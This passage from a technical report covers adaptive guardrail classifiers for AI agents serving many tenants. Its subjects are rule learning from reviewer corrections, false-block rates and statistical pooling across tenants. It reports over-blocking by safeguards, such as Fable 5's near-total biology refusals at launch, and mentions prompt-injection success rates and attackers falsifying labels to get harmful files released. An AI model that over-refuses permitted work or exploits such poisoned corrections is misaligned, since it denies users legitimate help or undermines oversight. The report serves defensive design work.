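$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(I_t) - \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i)\Big] = O\big(\sqrt{T \log K}\big).$$

Here $\ell_t(i)$ is the loss of classifier $i$ on item $t$, $I_t$ is the classifier the method picks, and $K$ is the number of classifiers. With three classifiers and 1,000 labelled items, the square root is about 33. Leaving out the constant factor, that is about 0.03 per item on a loss scale from −1 to 1. But if all three classifiers misclassify the auditor's files, no weighting of them will correct the mistake.

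### Rules that software writes from reported mistakes

A person can write a rule about one auditor in a minute, but 200 tenants may produce more corrections than anyone has time to turn into rules. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to maintain a checklist for each type of agent action. The checklist for moving a file, for example, may include checking whether the move would overwrite another file. One copy of the model retrieves the checks stored for similar actions, then revises, merges or adds to them. A second copy carries them out and deletes any that seem redundant, wrong or likely to block legitimate work. The remaining checks go back into storage.

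With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, AGrail blocked 4.4% of benign actions on the team's own benchmark of operating-system tasks. None of the benchmark's prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in material the agent reads, succeeded. On web pages with hidden malicious elements, an average of 17% of attacks still succeeded. AGrail can adapt without overrides, but it can also delete a check without human approval, including one the model has misclassified as excessive.

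LiSA, an adaptive guardrail by Kim and colleagues at Google and Seoul National University, learns from people's corrections without changing the underlying guardrail's weights. At the end of each day, a stronger language model reads the reported mistakes and writes up to three general rules, each of which recommends allowing or refusing. One example rule allows people in confidential jobs to share general or public information. LiSA merges rules with similar meanings and rebuilds the whole collection each time, so that overlapping rules don't accumulate.

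General rules fail where similar cases have different answers. LiSA therefore groups past cases by meaning and, for each group that contains both labels, writes a pair of local rules that specify the features on which the cases differ. ("Local" here means limited to one kind of situation and doesn't refer to a tenant's local layer.) One such group concerned telling others that a friend had attended a public lecture. The acceptable cases tended to involve interfaith dialogue, while the unacceptable ones tended to involve fringe groups with radical beliefs.

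Kim and colleagues show how much a split can help. If a group $z$ makes up a share $\Pr(z)$ of cases and reviewers refuse a fraction $\eta_z$ of it, then splitting the group can remove errors on at most this share of all cases:

$$\Pr(z)\,\min\{\eta_z,\ 1-\eta_z\}.$$

Suppose 200 of a provider's 1,000 reviewed transfers went to professional advisers, and 60 of those were harmful. Another 400 contained brochures, and 4 of those were harmful. A rule that allows or refuses every transfer in a group gets at least 60 adviser cases wrong, but as few as 4 brochure cases. Because the formula counts every error equally, it makes the adviser group look far more urgent. If a missed harm is instead weighted as 20 wrong refusals, the best rule for advisers is to refuse, with a weighted error of 140, and the best rule for brochures is to allow, with a weighted error of 80. The adviser group's error is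 then less than twice the brochure group's, rather than 15 times as large.

LiSA uses a general rule only after enough reports support it. If $s$ reports support a rule and $c$ contradict it, the posterior for the rule's accuracy is Beta($1+s$, $1+c$), and the 5% lower bound has to reach 0.55. With no contradictions, a rule passes after five supporting reports. It needs about seven if one report contradicts it, nine if two do, and 15 if five do. Local rules don't have to pass this test, because Kim and colleagues think it would hide the conflict that a local rule is meant to show.

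When a new case arrives, LiSA retrieves at most two general rules that have passed and two local ones. The guardrail model decides whether each rule applies, then gives its answer. If LiSA retrieves no rules, the guardrail decides as it did before.

### How well LiSA did in simulation

The simulations used two privacy benchmarks and AgentHarm, which covers harmful behaviour by AI agents. The privacy streams had 50 queries a day for ten days, and the AgentHarm stream had 60 a day for five days. Each night, every method received the correct labels for its own mistakes and was then tested on a fixed set of cases that it never learned from.

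The other methods differ mainly in what they store. Synapse keeps past cases and shows the guardrail similar ones. ReasoningBank turns mistakes into general rules but has neither local rules nor a gate. The table gives the average F1 score on the final day with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail, including runs where some reported labels were deliberately wrong.

| Method | What it stores | All labels right | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
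|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted guardrail | Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail | Checklists | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Synapse | Past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank | General rules | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | General and local rules | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

With correct labels, general rules did much better than stored cases because one correction could improve many later decisions. But a wrong label also affects many decisions when it becomes a general rule. With 20% of labels wrong, ReasoningBank, which uses general rules, did slightly worse than Synapse, which stores cases, so that a mistake affects only similar ones. A provider that doubts its reviewers' labels therefore has a reason to store them as cases until it has tested them.

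LiSA's gate made little difference when the labels were right. Removing it lowered the score only from 0.962 to 0.959, whereas removing the local rules lowered it to 0.931. With 20% wrong labels, LiSA scored 0.854 without a gate, about the same as ReasoningBank. It scored 0.883 with a simpler gate that used the share of supporting reports but ignored the number of reports, and 0.917 with its own lower-bound gate. The improvement over no gate is fairly clear, but the improvement over the simpler gate is less certain because the scores varied a lot across only five runs.

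LiSA's performance also depends on which model writes the rules. When Kim and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Flash-Lite in that role, the score fell from 0.962 to 0.915, a loss of about a third of LiSA's gain. The stronger model runs only when reports come in, so it doesn't delay individual decisions.

### What LiSA's gate guarantees

Kim and colleagues call LiSA "a practical path" to securing AI agents, but the default gate guarantees very little. If a rule passes, there is at least a 95% posterior probability that its accuracy is 0.55 or higher, so that its error rate is at most 0.45. In the remaining 5%, the error rate could be as high as 1. The expected error is therefore at most

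$$(1-0.55)+0.05 = 0.50,$$

which is no better than tossing a coin. This is a worst case. A rule with five supporting reports and no contradictions has an expected error of 1 in 7, or 14%, and one with 15 and five has 27%. But automatic release in the running example requires a chance of harm below 4.8%.

Raising the threshold alone can't bring the guarantee below 4.8%, because the second term stays at 0.05. Using a 1% lower bound and a threshold of 0.962 makes the guarantee strict enough, but a rule needs 120 supporting reports in a row to pass. The earlier test, in which the 5% lower bound must exceed 20/21, requires 61.

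A rule that blocks needs much less evidence. Blocking has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 21, so five reports of harm with no contradictions would be plenty. LiSA can use separate thresholds for rules that allow and rules that refuse, but Kim and colleagues set both to 0.55 in their experiments. They say they haven't shown that separate thresholds control the balance between the two kinds of error.

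The counts also don't measure a rule's accuracy, because when LiSA writes a rule, it counts every mistake reported that day, including unrelated ones. Suppose eight of the guardrail's nine mistakes were false blocks, and only one of the nine involved an auditor. A new rule that allows files to be sent to auditors would start with eight supporting reports and one contradicting report, and would pass the gate at once. If the model wrote two similar rules from that batch and LiSA merged them, the counts would double. A provider could avoid both problems by counting only the reports that each rule covers, and counting each report once.

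Once a rule is in use, the bias reverses, because mistaken decisions count against the rule but correct ones produce no report and so add no support. A rule with five supporting reports fails the gate after a single contradiction, even if it has made 100 correct decisions in between.

The simulated reports were also unusually complete. They were sparse in the sense that the methods heard only about mistakes, but they heard about every one, including every harmful action that the guardrail had allowed. A provider that reviews only blocked actions would hear about none of those. The wrong labels were random too, whereas tired reviewers mostly err towards release, and an attacker would choose which labels to falsify. (The section on errors and attacks returns to false reports that pass a gate.)

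Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have no results from live use. They also had to adapt Synapse and ReasoningBank, whose original versions handle longer agent tasks. ReasoningBank normally learns from both successes and failures, but here it learned only from failures, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method. F1 doesn't show how many of the remaining errors were missed harms. The simulations give good reason to use local rules and a gate based on the amount of evidence, but they don't show that five reports are enough to let files out of a company.

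### Errors that start an investigation

Uber treats reported errors more cautiously. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that checks users' requests to the company's AI agents and the agents' replies. Each agent has its own lists of what to allow, and all agents share a central list of known attacks. A general-purpose language model takes the applicable lists as input and outputs a single token, allow or block.

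An error can trigger an investigation but never changes the active policy automatically. A stronger model evaluates the interaction without access to the guardrail's decision. People then settle the cases where the model and guardrail disagree and check a sample of those where they agree. A separate program groups the errors and drafts a change to a copy of the policy, but it can't alter labels or approve its own draft. After testing, a person must approve each version before it goes live.

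Pal and colleagues preferred to put corrections in written lists that a model reads, because one model could serve every agent. Searching stored examples was the fastest option, but every agent's examples needed upkeep, and the search worked poorly on new kinds of request. A fine-tuned classifier (one with retrained weights) worked well for agents in its training data but less well for new agents or after a policy change. The comparison uses ratings such as "medium" and "high" without scores, so it's hard to tell how large the differences were.

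They do report scores for changes to the lists, from a test with 2,000 messages. The model was right 85.7% of the time with only a general description of the agent. Adding a list of permitted requests and replies raised this to 93.2%, and one round of edits based on the errors raised it to 95.9%. The edits cut the share of unacceptable messages that got through from 9.9% to 4.7%, while false blocks stayed near 3.6%.

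Those edits drew on the same messages that produced the score. In a fairer test, the team edited the list using half of the messages and scored it on the other half, and accuracy still rose from 92.4% to 96.0%. In a three-way split, a second round of edits raised accuracy from 96.1% to 96.7%, which could easily be chance with fewer than 700 messages in each part. Most of the messages were artificial, and their labels came from the same lists that the guardrail reads. The test therefore measures how well the model follows a list but can't show whether the list suits real users. Pal and colleagues also report production rates below 1% for false blocks and below 2% for wrongly allowed messages, but not the number of cases behind them.

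The same experiment shows why an operator should estimate the harm from both kinds of error before adding a rule. Adding a list of forbidden requests reduced the share of unacceptable messages that got through from 4.7% to 2.0% but raised the share of acceptable messages that were blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%. Pal and colleagues preferred the version without the list because its overall accuracy was higher. If letting an unacceptable message through is 20 times as harmful as blocking an acceptable one, the list would more than halve the total harm on their test, where about half the messages are unacceptable. If only 1 message in 100 were unacceptable, the list would nearly double the harm. The two versions would do equal harm if about 8% of messages were unacceptable.

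Neither team tested the other's approach, so there is no direct evidence on which works better. Investigating errors delays every correction, and 200 tenants could produce more errors than the provider can investigate. A provider might let software add blocking rules for the tenant that reported the problem, since a mistake there would affect only that tenant, and require a person to approve any rule that allows something or affects other tenants. It should still limit how much one automatic rule can block, because a broad rule could stop a tenant's work.

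### Editing the policy that a classifier reads

Older classifiers learned a policy only from labelled examples, so changing the policy meant relabelling the examples and retraining. *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) describes CoPE, a model used by Willner's company, Zentropi. CoPE takes the policy as part of its input, so an operator can change its decisions by editing the written policy. It has 9 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Willner reports that it takes less than 200 milliseconds per item and matches GPT-4o's accuracy at applying a given policy.

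As an example, he built a classifier for requests to undress or sexualise real people in photos. A solid draft took about 30 minutes, and refining difficult cases took another 30. He says the classifier performs well on the real examples he used, but he hasn't tried it on a second set, where he expects somewhat lower accuracy. He also says the method suits policies people can apply consistently, and that performance in other languages is hard to confirm. The hour covers only a first version, and a provider with 200 tenants would need longer to find out how the new text affects everything else.

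An edit to a written rule can also fail because the model doesn't follow it. Willner says that even the most advanced general models tend to classify in line with their own safety training, whatever the policy says, and that his team trained CoPE to avoid this. A provider can test for this problem by reversing a rule in a test copy. If the rule now forbids sending files to auditors and the model still allows it, the model is relying on something other than the written rule.

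Policy text is also a poor place for a long list of exceptions because the model reads all of it for every decision. Pal and colleagues found that instructions and policy made up about 93% of their guardrail's input, and they cache the processed form of this shared text to save time. If the provider listed 200 tenants' auditors in one shared document, the model would have to read 199 irrelevant entries each time and could apply the wrong one. Loading only the current tenant's entries avoids both problems.

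### Retraining the weights

Retraining can take a lot of work, as the example of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 shows. In its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company later explained that it had blocked almost all biology queries at launch because it judged that help with a biological weapon could be catastrophic. When the classifier fires, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

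Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the correction, which took several weeks. The company first rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules separating permitted from restricted content, and described benign uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, then created new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It checked that the new version still "generally" triggered on harmful and dual-use research. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

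That figure counts all fallbacks, including correct ones. For every 100 fallbacks at launch, about 15 remained after the update. If the new classifier still catches everything it should, at least 85 of the original 100 were unnecessary. Otherwise, some of the reduction comes from harms it now misses. Anthropic gives no miss rate from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much.

Some reductions in false positives also come from a change of policy. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them. Blocking the same request can be correct under the old policy but a false positive under the new one, so an operator should score the old and new classifiers against the same policy. Updates can also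 add false positives. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more of them as the company refined a different set of classifiers to respond to new threats.

One reason retraining takes so much checking is forgetting, in which training on new examples makes a model worse at old ones. Training moves the weights $w$ in small steps that reduce the loss on the new examples. To a first approximation, one step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on an old example by

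$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{old}}(w) \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}(w).$$

Each gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, and the loss on the old example goes up.

Suppose a simple classifier computes the log-odds of harm as −3, plus 4 if the recipient is outside the company, plus 1 if the address is a personal account. A file sent to the auditor has log-odds of 1, or a 73% risk, and a file sent to a personal account has log-odds of 2, or 88%. The provider trains the classifier only on the auditor's files until their risk falls to 12%, which is log-odds of −2. Only the starting value and the weight for outside recipients affect the score of those files, so training lowers each by 1.5. This also lowers the risk for a file sent to a personal account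 from 88% to 27%, although nobody labelled such a file as safe.

The effect would probably be smaller in a large model, which has more ways to tell an auditor from a personal account. The usual remedy is to mix old labelled examples into the new training data, but a rare correction may then have little effect. For example, 61 releases to an auditor make up about 0.06% of a training set of 100,000 examples. Counting each one 100 times raises their share to nearly 6%, but any mistaken release then counts 100 times too. In the earlier example with imperfect reviewers, 8 of 26 releases were mistakes.

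Retraining also takes about as much work for ten corrections as for 10,000, so operators tend to save corrections up. Local rules and stored cases can protect a tenant in the meantime. After the update, the provider also has to check tenants' rules, stored cases and thresholds, because the same score may mean something different under the new model. A tenant's threshold of 0.8 might block twice as many files as before, and an exception written for the old model's mistake might now release files that the new model would correctly block.

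Shared weights can't store a correction that applies to only one tenant if the classifier's input doesn't identify the tenant. Identical transfers can then have opposite labels, and training can only fit the average. For example, if one tenant in 200 allows a transfer and all tenants send it equally often, the retrained classifier will give it a 0.5% probability of being acceptable and keep blocking it for the tenant that asked for the change.

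## Sharing what is learned between tenants

A classifier that can't distinguish between tenants has to give all 200 the same answer. At the other extreme, the provider could build a separate learner for each tenant, but the learner for a tenant with four reviewed blocks would have almost no data. Partial pooling is a compromise that estimates each tenant's rate from both its own cases and other tenants' cases, giving more weight to its own as they accumulate.

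The table compares the three designs, assuming that tenants' true false-block shares follow the Beta(2, 8) distribution used earlier, which has a mean of 20%. Each figure is the root-mean-square error, in percentage points, in the estimate of one tenant's share.

| Reviewed blocks at the tenant | One rate for all tenants | Tenant's own record only | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 19 | 10 |
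| 12 | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| 100 | 12 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| 400 | 12 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

A tenant's own record is a worse guide than the average of all tenants after four cases, but a much better one after 100, when pooling adds little. Partial pooling does at least as well as the alternatives in every row, but only because the provider here knows how tenants differ.

### A two-level model

Partial pooling uses a model with two levels. At the upper level, tenant $i$'s true share $\theta_i$ comes from a distribution common to all tenants. At the lower level, the number of releases $s_i$ among its $n_i$ reviewed blocks depends on that share and on chance:

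$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(a, b), \qquad s_i \sim \text{Binomial}(n_i, \theta_i).$$

The common distribution then serves as every tenant's prior, and the usual update gives the estimate

$$\frac{a+s_i}{a+b+n_i}.$$

Two tenants that each released 75% of their blocks can get different estimates. With a common Beta(2, 8) prior, a tenant that released 3 of 4 blocks gets an estimate of 5/14, or 0.36, while one that released 300 of 400 gets 302/410, or 0.74. The first tenant may well have the same true share as the second, but four cases are too few to show it.

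The prior strength no longer has to be a guess, because it follows from how much tenants differ. If their true shares have mean $m$ and variance $V$, then

$$a+b = \frac{m(1-m)}{V} - 1.$$

As in the earlier table of prior strengths, a standard deviation of 12 points between tenants gives a prior strength of 10, and one of 4 points gives about 100. The prior is stronger when tenants are more alike because data from one tenant is then better evidence about the others.

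The provider sees only the raw shares, though, and chance spreads those further apart than the true ones. Suppose each of the 200 tenants has four reviewed blocks. The raw shares will have a standard deviation of about 23 points, and putting that into the formula gives a strength of only 2. When every tenant has $n$ cases, the provider can remove the part due to chance:

$$V = \frac{nV_{\text{raw}} - m(1-m)}{n-1} = \frac{4 \times 0.0509 - 0.16}{3} \approx 0.0145.$$

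This is the variance of Beta(2, 8), so the strength is 10 again. (If tenants have different numbers of cases, software can search for the $a$ and $b$ that make all the records together most likely.)

Four cases per tenant are compatible with a strength anywhere from roughly 5 to 55, which puts the estimate for the tenant with 3 releases out of 4 between 0.24 and 0.44. With 20 cases per tenant, the range for the strength narrows to about 7 to 15.

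### Tenants that fall into groups

A single Beta distribution works badly when tenants fall into distinct groups. Suppose 175 tenants have false-block shares around 10%, following Beta(2, 18), and the other 25 have shares around 90%, following Beta(18, 2). The average is still 20%, but the spread is so large that the formula gives a strength of only 1.2, and each tenant's estimate relies almost entirely on its own records. A two-group model keeps both priors and estimates which group each tenant probably belongs to. This is the mixture prior from earlier, with both parts now derived from tenants' records.

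| Released out of 4 | Estimate with a single Beta | Estimate with two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

After 3 releases out of 4, the tenant has an 82% probability of belonging to the smaller group. A result of 2 out of 4 fits both groups equally well, and the averaged estimate of 0.25 is then misleading because hardly any tenant has a share near 25%. The provider should review more of that tenant's cases before acting on it.

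If the provider knows the groups in advance, for example by industry, it can give each industry its own prior and draw those priors from a common one, forming a tree. *Deep Hierarchy in Bandits* (2022) analyses such trees for Thompson sampling. Its upper bound on the losses from learning contains a factor that grows exponentially with the height of the tree. The actual losses could be much lower, but a provider should have a good reason for each extra level.

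Research on online communities suggests that a provider may do better to share what it learns by type of harm than by tenant, while letting each tenant apply its own criteria. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) trained one classifier per Reddit community on comments that moderators had deleted, and found that communities often shared a norm such as "be civil" but judged violations by different criteria. *MoMoE* (2025) combined several specialist models into one moderation system. Specialists in one kind of norm violation gave consistently strong results, while the results from specialists in one community varied with the community being moderated. A new community also has no moderation history to train on, so it needs specialists trained elsewhere.

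### Shared and personal weights in spam filters

So far the tenants have shared only rates. A classifier can also share what it learns about content, and Yahoo tried this on email in 2009. Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009), in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, gave the filter one set of word weights $w_0$ for everyone and another set $w_u$ for each user $u$. An email with word counts $x$ then had the score

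$$x \cdot (w_0 + w_u).$$

In Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues' *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (2009), a user called Barney likes emails that mention Viagra. The filter learns that the word generally indicates spam, and separately learns that it doesn't for Barney.

The same design solves the provider's problem with the auditor. In the simple classifier of the previous section, a file for the auditor had log-odds of harm of 1. Adding a weight of −3 that applies only to this tenant's files for the auditor lowers the log-odds to −2. Scores stay the same for files sent to personal accounts and for everything at the other 199 tenants.

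The main difficulty was storing the weights, because 40 million distinct words and roughly 400,000 users made about 16 trillion personal weights possible. The filter used a hash function, which turns any text into a number within a fixed range, to assign each word and each user-word pair to one of about 4 million slots. Many pairs shared a slot, but a second hash function gave each entry a plus or minus sign, so the effects of collisions tended to cancel out.

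Weinberger and colleagues trained the filter on ten days of email and tested it on the next four, using 3.2 million messages in all. They set the threshold so that it classed exactly 1% of legitimate test messages as spam. The combined filter let through 30% less spam than a filter with only shared weights. The reduction was up to 65% for users who had labelled a lot of email and almost 20% for users who had labelled none.

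That last group had no trained weights of their own. Weinberger and colleagues suggest that personal weights absorbed other users' unusual tastes, which left the shared weights closer to what most people call spam. But Attenberg and colleagues found that when there were too few slots, users who labelled heavily gained at the expense of everyone else. In a public dataset, they also had 20% or 40% of users label at random, and the combined filter still beat the shared one when it had enough slots.

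Yahoo didn't allow the team to publish absolute error rates, so the 30% reduction could be large or small in practice. The 1% limit also applied to all users together, so some may have lost more legitimate mail than before. Neither paper tested purely personal filters at scale, because many users had no labels to train one. *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse* (2025) tested a separate model for each server on the social network Mastodon. These models detected bots best, followed by harmful content. Bots presumably look similar across servers, while servers differ more over what they consider harmful.

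### Predicting one user's permissions from other users' choices

An AI agent often needs permission to use someone's data, but most people haven't made enough decisions to train a model just for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what a personal assistant should share in imagined situations involving matters such as health and finance. They predicted each person's answers in two ways. They gave a language model the person's earlier answers as examples, and they used collaborative filtering to find other people with similar answers.

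The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history for the person, and answers from one to four of the person's requests improved it by 10.8%. When Wu and colleagues kept only the most confident predictions, accuracy reached 94.4%, but the system left many decisions to the user.

Even an accuracy of 94.4% is below the 95.2% needed for automatic release in the running example. Accuracy also isn't quite the right measure, because it counts a wrongly withheld item the same as a wrongly shared one. The system's precision was 92.8%, so if a positive prediction means "share", the person would have withheld about 7% of the data it shared. The participants also knew the situations were imaginary and often granted too much or too little, so a perfect predictor would repeat their mistakes. Other people's choices could still be a good source of suggestions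 for a tenant's administrator to accept or reject.

### Learning the prior while choosing cases

The provider doesn't need a complete set of records before it can pool them. Kveton, Konobeev and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Thompson Sampling*, consider a series of bandit problems that all come from one unknown prior. In the running example, each tenant would be one problem, in which the system chooses what kind of transfer to audit. The method works through the tenants in turn:

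1. Draw a prior at random, according to the current belief about which prior is right.
2. Use it to run ordinary Thompson sampling at the next tenant for a fixed number of reviews.
3. Update the belief about the prior from that tenant's results, and move on.

The simplest version chooses between a few candidate priors. One simulation had two options and two candidates. Under the first candidate, the first option succeeds 75% of the time on average and the second 25%. Under the second candidate, the rates are reversed. A single success with the first option therefore triples the odds of the first candidate relative to the second. The simulation covered 20 problems with 200 choices each. After a few problems, the method did nearly as well as Thompson sampling with the true prior.

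Choosing from a list of candidate priors is a poor fit for tenants that fall into groups, because the method assumes that the same prior applies to all of them. Given the 175 and 25 tenants above, it would settle on Beta(2, 18) and start each of the 25 with the wrong prior. The provider would have to track each tenant's group separately.

Kveton and colleagues also prove an upper limit on regret, measured here against always choosing the best option. For $m$ problems with $n$ choices among $K$ options, and leaving out constant factors, its main terms are

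$$\sqrt{K}\left(\sqrt{n+rK}-\sqrt{rK}\right)m \;+\; Kn^2\sqrt{m},$$

where $r$ is the variance of a single result divided by the variance between problems. Even a method that knew the prior would face the first term. The second is the price of learning the prior, and it becomes relatively small as $m$ grows. But with the values from one of their simulations ($K=2$, $n=200$, $r=100$), the second term stays larger until there have been more than 90 million problems. For a provider with 200 tenants, the simulations are better evidence than the proof. The proof also assumes normally distributed results with known variances, and at least one try of every option in each problem.

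*Hierarchical Bayesian Bandits* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2021) lets tenants arrive in any order and several at once, which is closer to the provider's situation. In each round, the method draws a value for the common mean. For each active tenant, it then draws a value from that tenant's posterior, given the common mean and the tenant's history, and chooses accordingly. Learning the common mean adds much less to the regret bound with this method. With the values from the paper's simulation and 200 tenants handled one at a time, it adds only about 2% to the main term.

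The formula for the common mean also shows how much each tenant influences it. With a prior strength of 10, a tenant with $n$ cases has a weight proportional to $n/(n+10)$. One with 400 cases therefore counts only 3.4 times as much as one with 4, whereas adding up raw counts would give it 100 times as much. (A dominant tenant can still distort a pool built from raw counts, as the next section explains.)

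Hong and colleagues assume that the spread between tenants is known, that results follow a normal distribution, and that tenants are independent draws from one population. They bound only the average regret over that population, so an unusual tenant could still do badly. Kveton and colleagues found that the benefit of a learned prior nearly disappears when the spread between tenants is as large as the initial uncertainty about their common mean. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *No Regrets for Learning the Prior in Bandits* (2021) reports experiments in which a similar method performed well despite a wrong starting belief about the prior. *Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (2025) extends the approach to sequences of linked decisions, learns the spread from data, and widens the learned prior in case it is wrong.

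### When pooling does harm

Instead of assuming a common distribution, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Bandit Learning Through Heterogeneous Feedback Aggregation*, assume only that any two learners' average results for the same option differ by at most $\epsilon$. Their method estimates each option by giving weight $\lambda$ to the learner's own average and $1-\lambda$ to everyone else's. It picks the $\lambda$ that minimises the margin of error

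$$c\sqrt{\frac{\lambda^2}{n}+\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{N}} + (1-\lambda)\epsilon,$$

where $n$ is the number of the learner's own results, $N$ is the number from others, and $c$ sets the level of caution. The square root covers chance, and the last term covers the bias from using data about someone else.

If the others have supplied almost unlimited data, the method uses only their data until the learner's own margin, $c/\sqrt{n}$, falls below $\epsilon$, then switches to the learner's own data. In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, where $\epsilon$ was 0.15, the switch would come after the learner had about 1,000 results of its own per option.

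The method does at most a constant factor worse than separate learners. It does much better when many options are clearly bad for everyone, because the learners can share the work of ruling them out. In simulations with 20 learners and 10 options, it beat separate learning when six or eight of the options were clearly bad, and matched it when none were. Simply merging everyone's data did badly even when only two options were close competitors, because the best option for the group wasn't the best for each learner.

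However, the provider would have to know $\epsilon$. Wang and colleagues prove that without a value for $\epsilon$, any method that is reliable on every problem can do little better than separate learning on a large class of problems.

The provider can make some decisions from pooled data alone, but not others. If only about 20% of files sent to personal email accounts are acceptable at most tenants, the provider can start by blocking them at a new tenant without any evidence from that tenant. But suppose 97% of files for auditors are acceptable at one tenant and 93% at another. The release threshold of 95.2% lies between these rates, so the provider needs each tenant's own cases to decide whether to release its files.

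A prior learned from other tenants can hide a lack of local evidence. Suppose other tenants' records on auditors give a common distribution of Beta(19, 1), with a mean of 95%. A new tenant's lower credible bound then passes the threshold after 43 straight releases, instead of the 61 required with a flat prior. If the common distribution were Beta(62, 1), the permission would open before the tenant had sent any files, even though nobody had checked that the address belonged to its auditor. The provider should use pooled evidence to shorten the local test, but should always require one.

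### What tenants may not change

Evidence from one tenant isn't always enough to justify a permission for that tenant, because a mistake may harm others. Suppose blocking an acceptable file loses the tenant 1, while a leak of its clients' data loses the tenant 5 and the clients another 15. Counting only its own loss, the tenant would want to allow any file with at least a 5 in 6 chance of being acceptable. Counting the full loss of 20 raises that threshold to 20 in 21. At a 90% chance, allowing the file has an expected loss of 0.5 for the tenant but 2 in total, compared with 0.9 for blocking it.

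So a tenant should be free to loosen a rule only if it bears most of the harm and knows something the provider doesn't, such as who its auditor is. If the harm falls on other people, the provider should set a minimum level of protection that tenants can raise but not lower. It might divide the file-sending category like this:

| Setting | May a tenant loosen it? | May a tenant tighten it? | Who approves a loosening? |
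|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant's own plans and accounts, to a named adviser | Yes | Yes | The tenant's administrator |
| Clients' personal data, to a named adviser | Only down to the provider's minimum | Yes | The administrator, after the provider has checked the recipient |
| Passwords and access keys, to anyone outside | No | It is already a full block | Nobody |
| The share of allowed files that people audit | No | Yes, by asking for more | Nobody |

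Some companies already set limits of this kind, such as Anthropic's ban on sending secrets outside and Microsoft's conditions for allowing suspected malware. When the limit is a threshold, the provider can enforce it in code by blocking at the lower of the tenant's threshold and its own.

The provider has to set these minimums, since no single tenant represents the people outside it, though the law may already set some of them. Within those limits, an administrator should decide for the tenant. An employee waiting to send a file should only be able to request an exception. Tightening the classifier can also hurt outsiders. A community that removes more posts silences the people who wrote them, which is one reason European law lets users contest removals.

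The provider also has to keep local exceptions out of the shared evidence. If 25 tenants allow their auditors to receive client records and the provider counts those releases as misreadings by the classifier, the common rate will rise and every new tenant will start with a more permissive prior. The provider can use the reason recorded with each override to identify and exclude these exceptions.

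### What pooled corrections reveal

Even a simple average can reveal a tenant's record. Suppose the provider publishes totals showing that reviewers released 800 of 4,000 blocks. A new tenant joins, nothing else changes, and the totals become 818 of 4,020. Anyone who knows which tenant joined can work out that it released 18 of its 20 blocks.

Shared rules and stored cases can reveal more. If a shared rule allows files to be sent to a particular accountancy firm, other tenants can infer that somebody uses that firm. A competitor could find this out without seeing the rule, by sending the firm a harmless test file and checking whether it gets through. Hashing, as in the Yahoo filter, doesn't hide the information. Someone with a copy of the weights and the hash function could look up the weight for any user and word, and collisions would only make the result less certain.

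The provider can require that several tenants make the same correction independently before it enters the shared model. If there are 200 tenants and the threshold is five, a valid correction made by only four never spreads, and each of the four has to keep it locally. This does little harm if the correction grants a permission, but more if it fixes a misreading, because the classifier will keep making that mistake for the other 196 tenants.

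For averages, there is a more precise method called differential privacy. The provider adds random noise, so that changing any one tenant's record can alter the probability of any published result by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. (It is unrelated to the $\epsilon$ that measured differences between learners.) If the provider averages the release shares of $N$ tenants, one tenant can move the average by at most $1/N$. Noise from a Laplace distribution, a standard choice, then needs a standard deviation of

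$$\frac{\sqrt{2}}{N\varepsilon}.$$

With 200 tenants and $\varepsilon = 1$, this noise is 0.7 percentage points, which is small compared with the 12 points by which tenants typically differ from the average. In a group of 10 tenants it is 14 points, which makes the group's average almost useless as a prior. Each new publication also reveals a little more information. To keep the same total guarantee over 12 monthly updates, the provider could divide $\varepsilon$ by 12, but the noise for all 200 tenants would rise to 8.5 points. Updating the common distribution once a year would reduce accuracy much less, and each tenant's own counts could still change daily because they never leave its local layer.

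## How one error or attack reaches every tenant

The 200 tenants share one model so that a correction at one can help the others, but sharing also spreads mistakes. The provider might apply a correction to every tenant when it is valid only for one, train the classifier on labels that its own decisions have distorted, or accept false corrections from someone who wants a harmful file to get through.

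### One large tenant in a small pool

Suppose the provider has added a new category and now has 1,000 reviewed blocks. One large tenant supplied 900 of them and released 90%, because the category covers something it legitimately does every day. Fifty smaller tenants supplied two each, and together they released 10%. The other 149 tenants have no reviews yet. Adding up the raw counts gives

$$\frac{810 + 10}{900 + 100} = 0.82.$$

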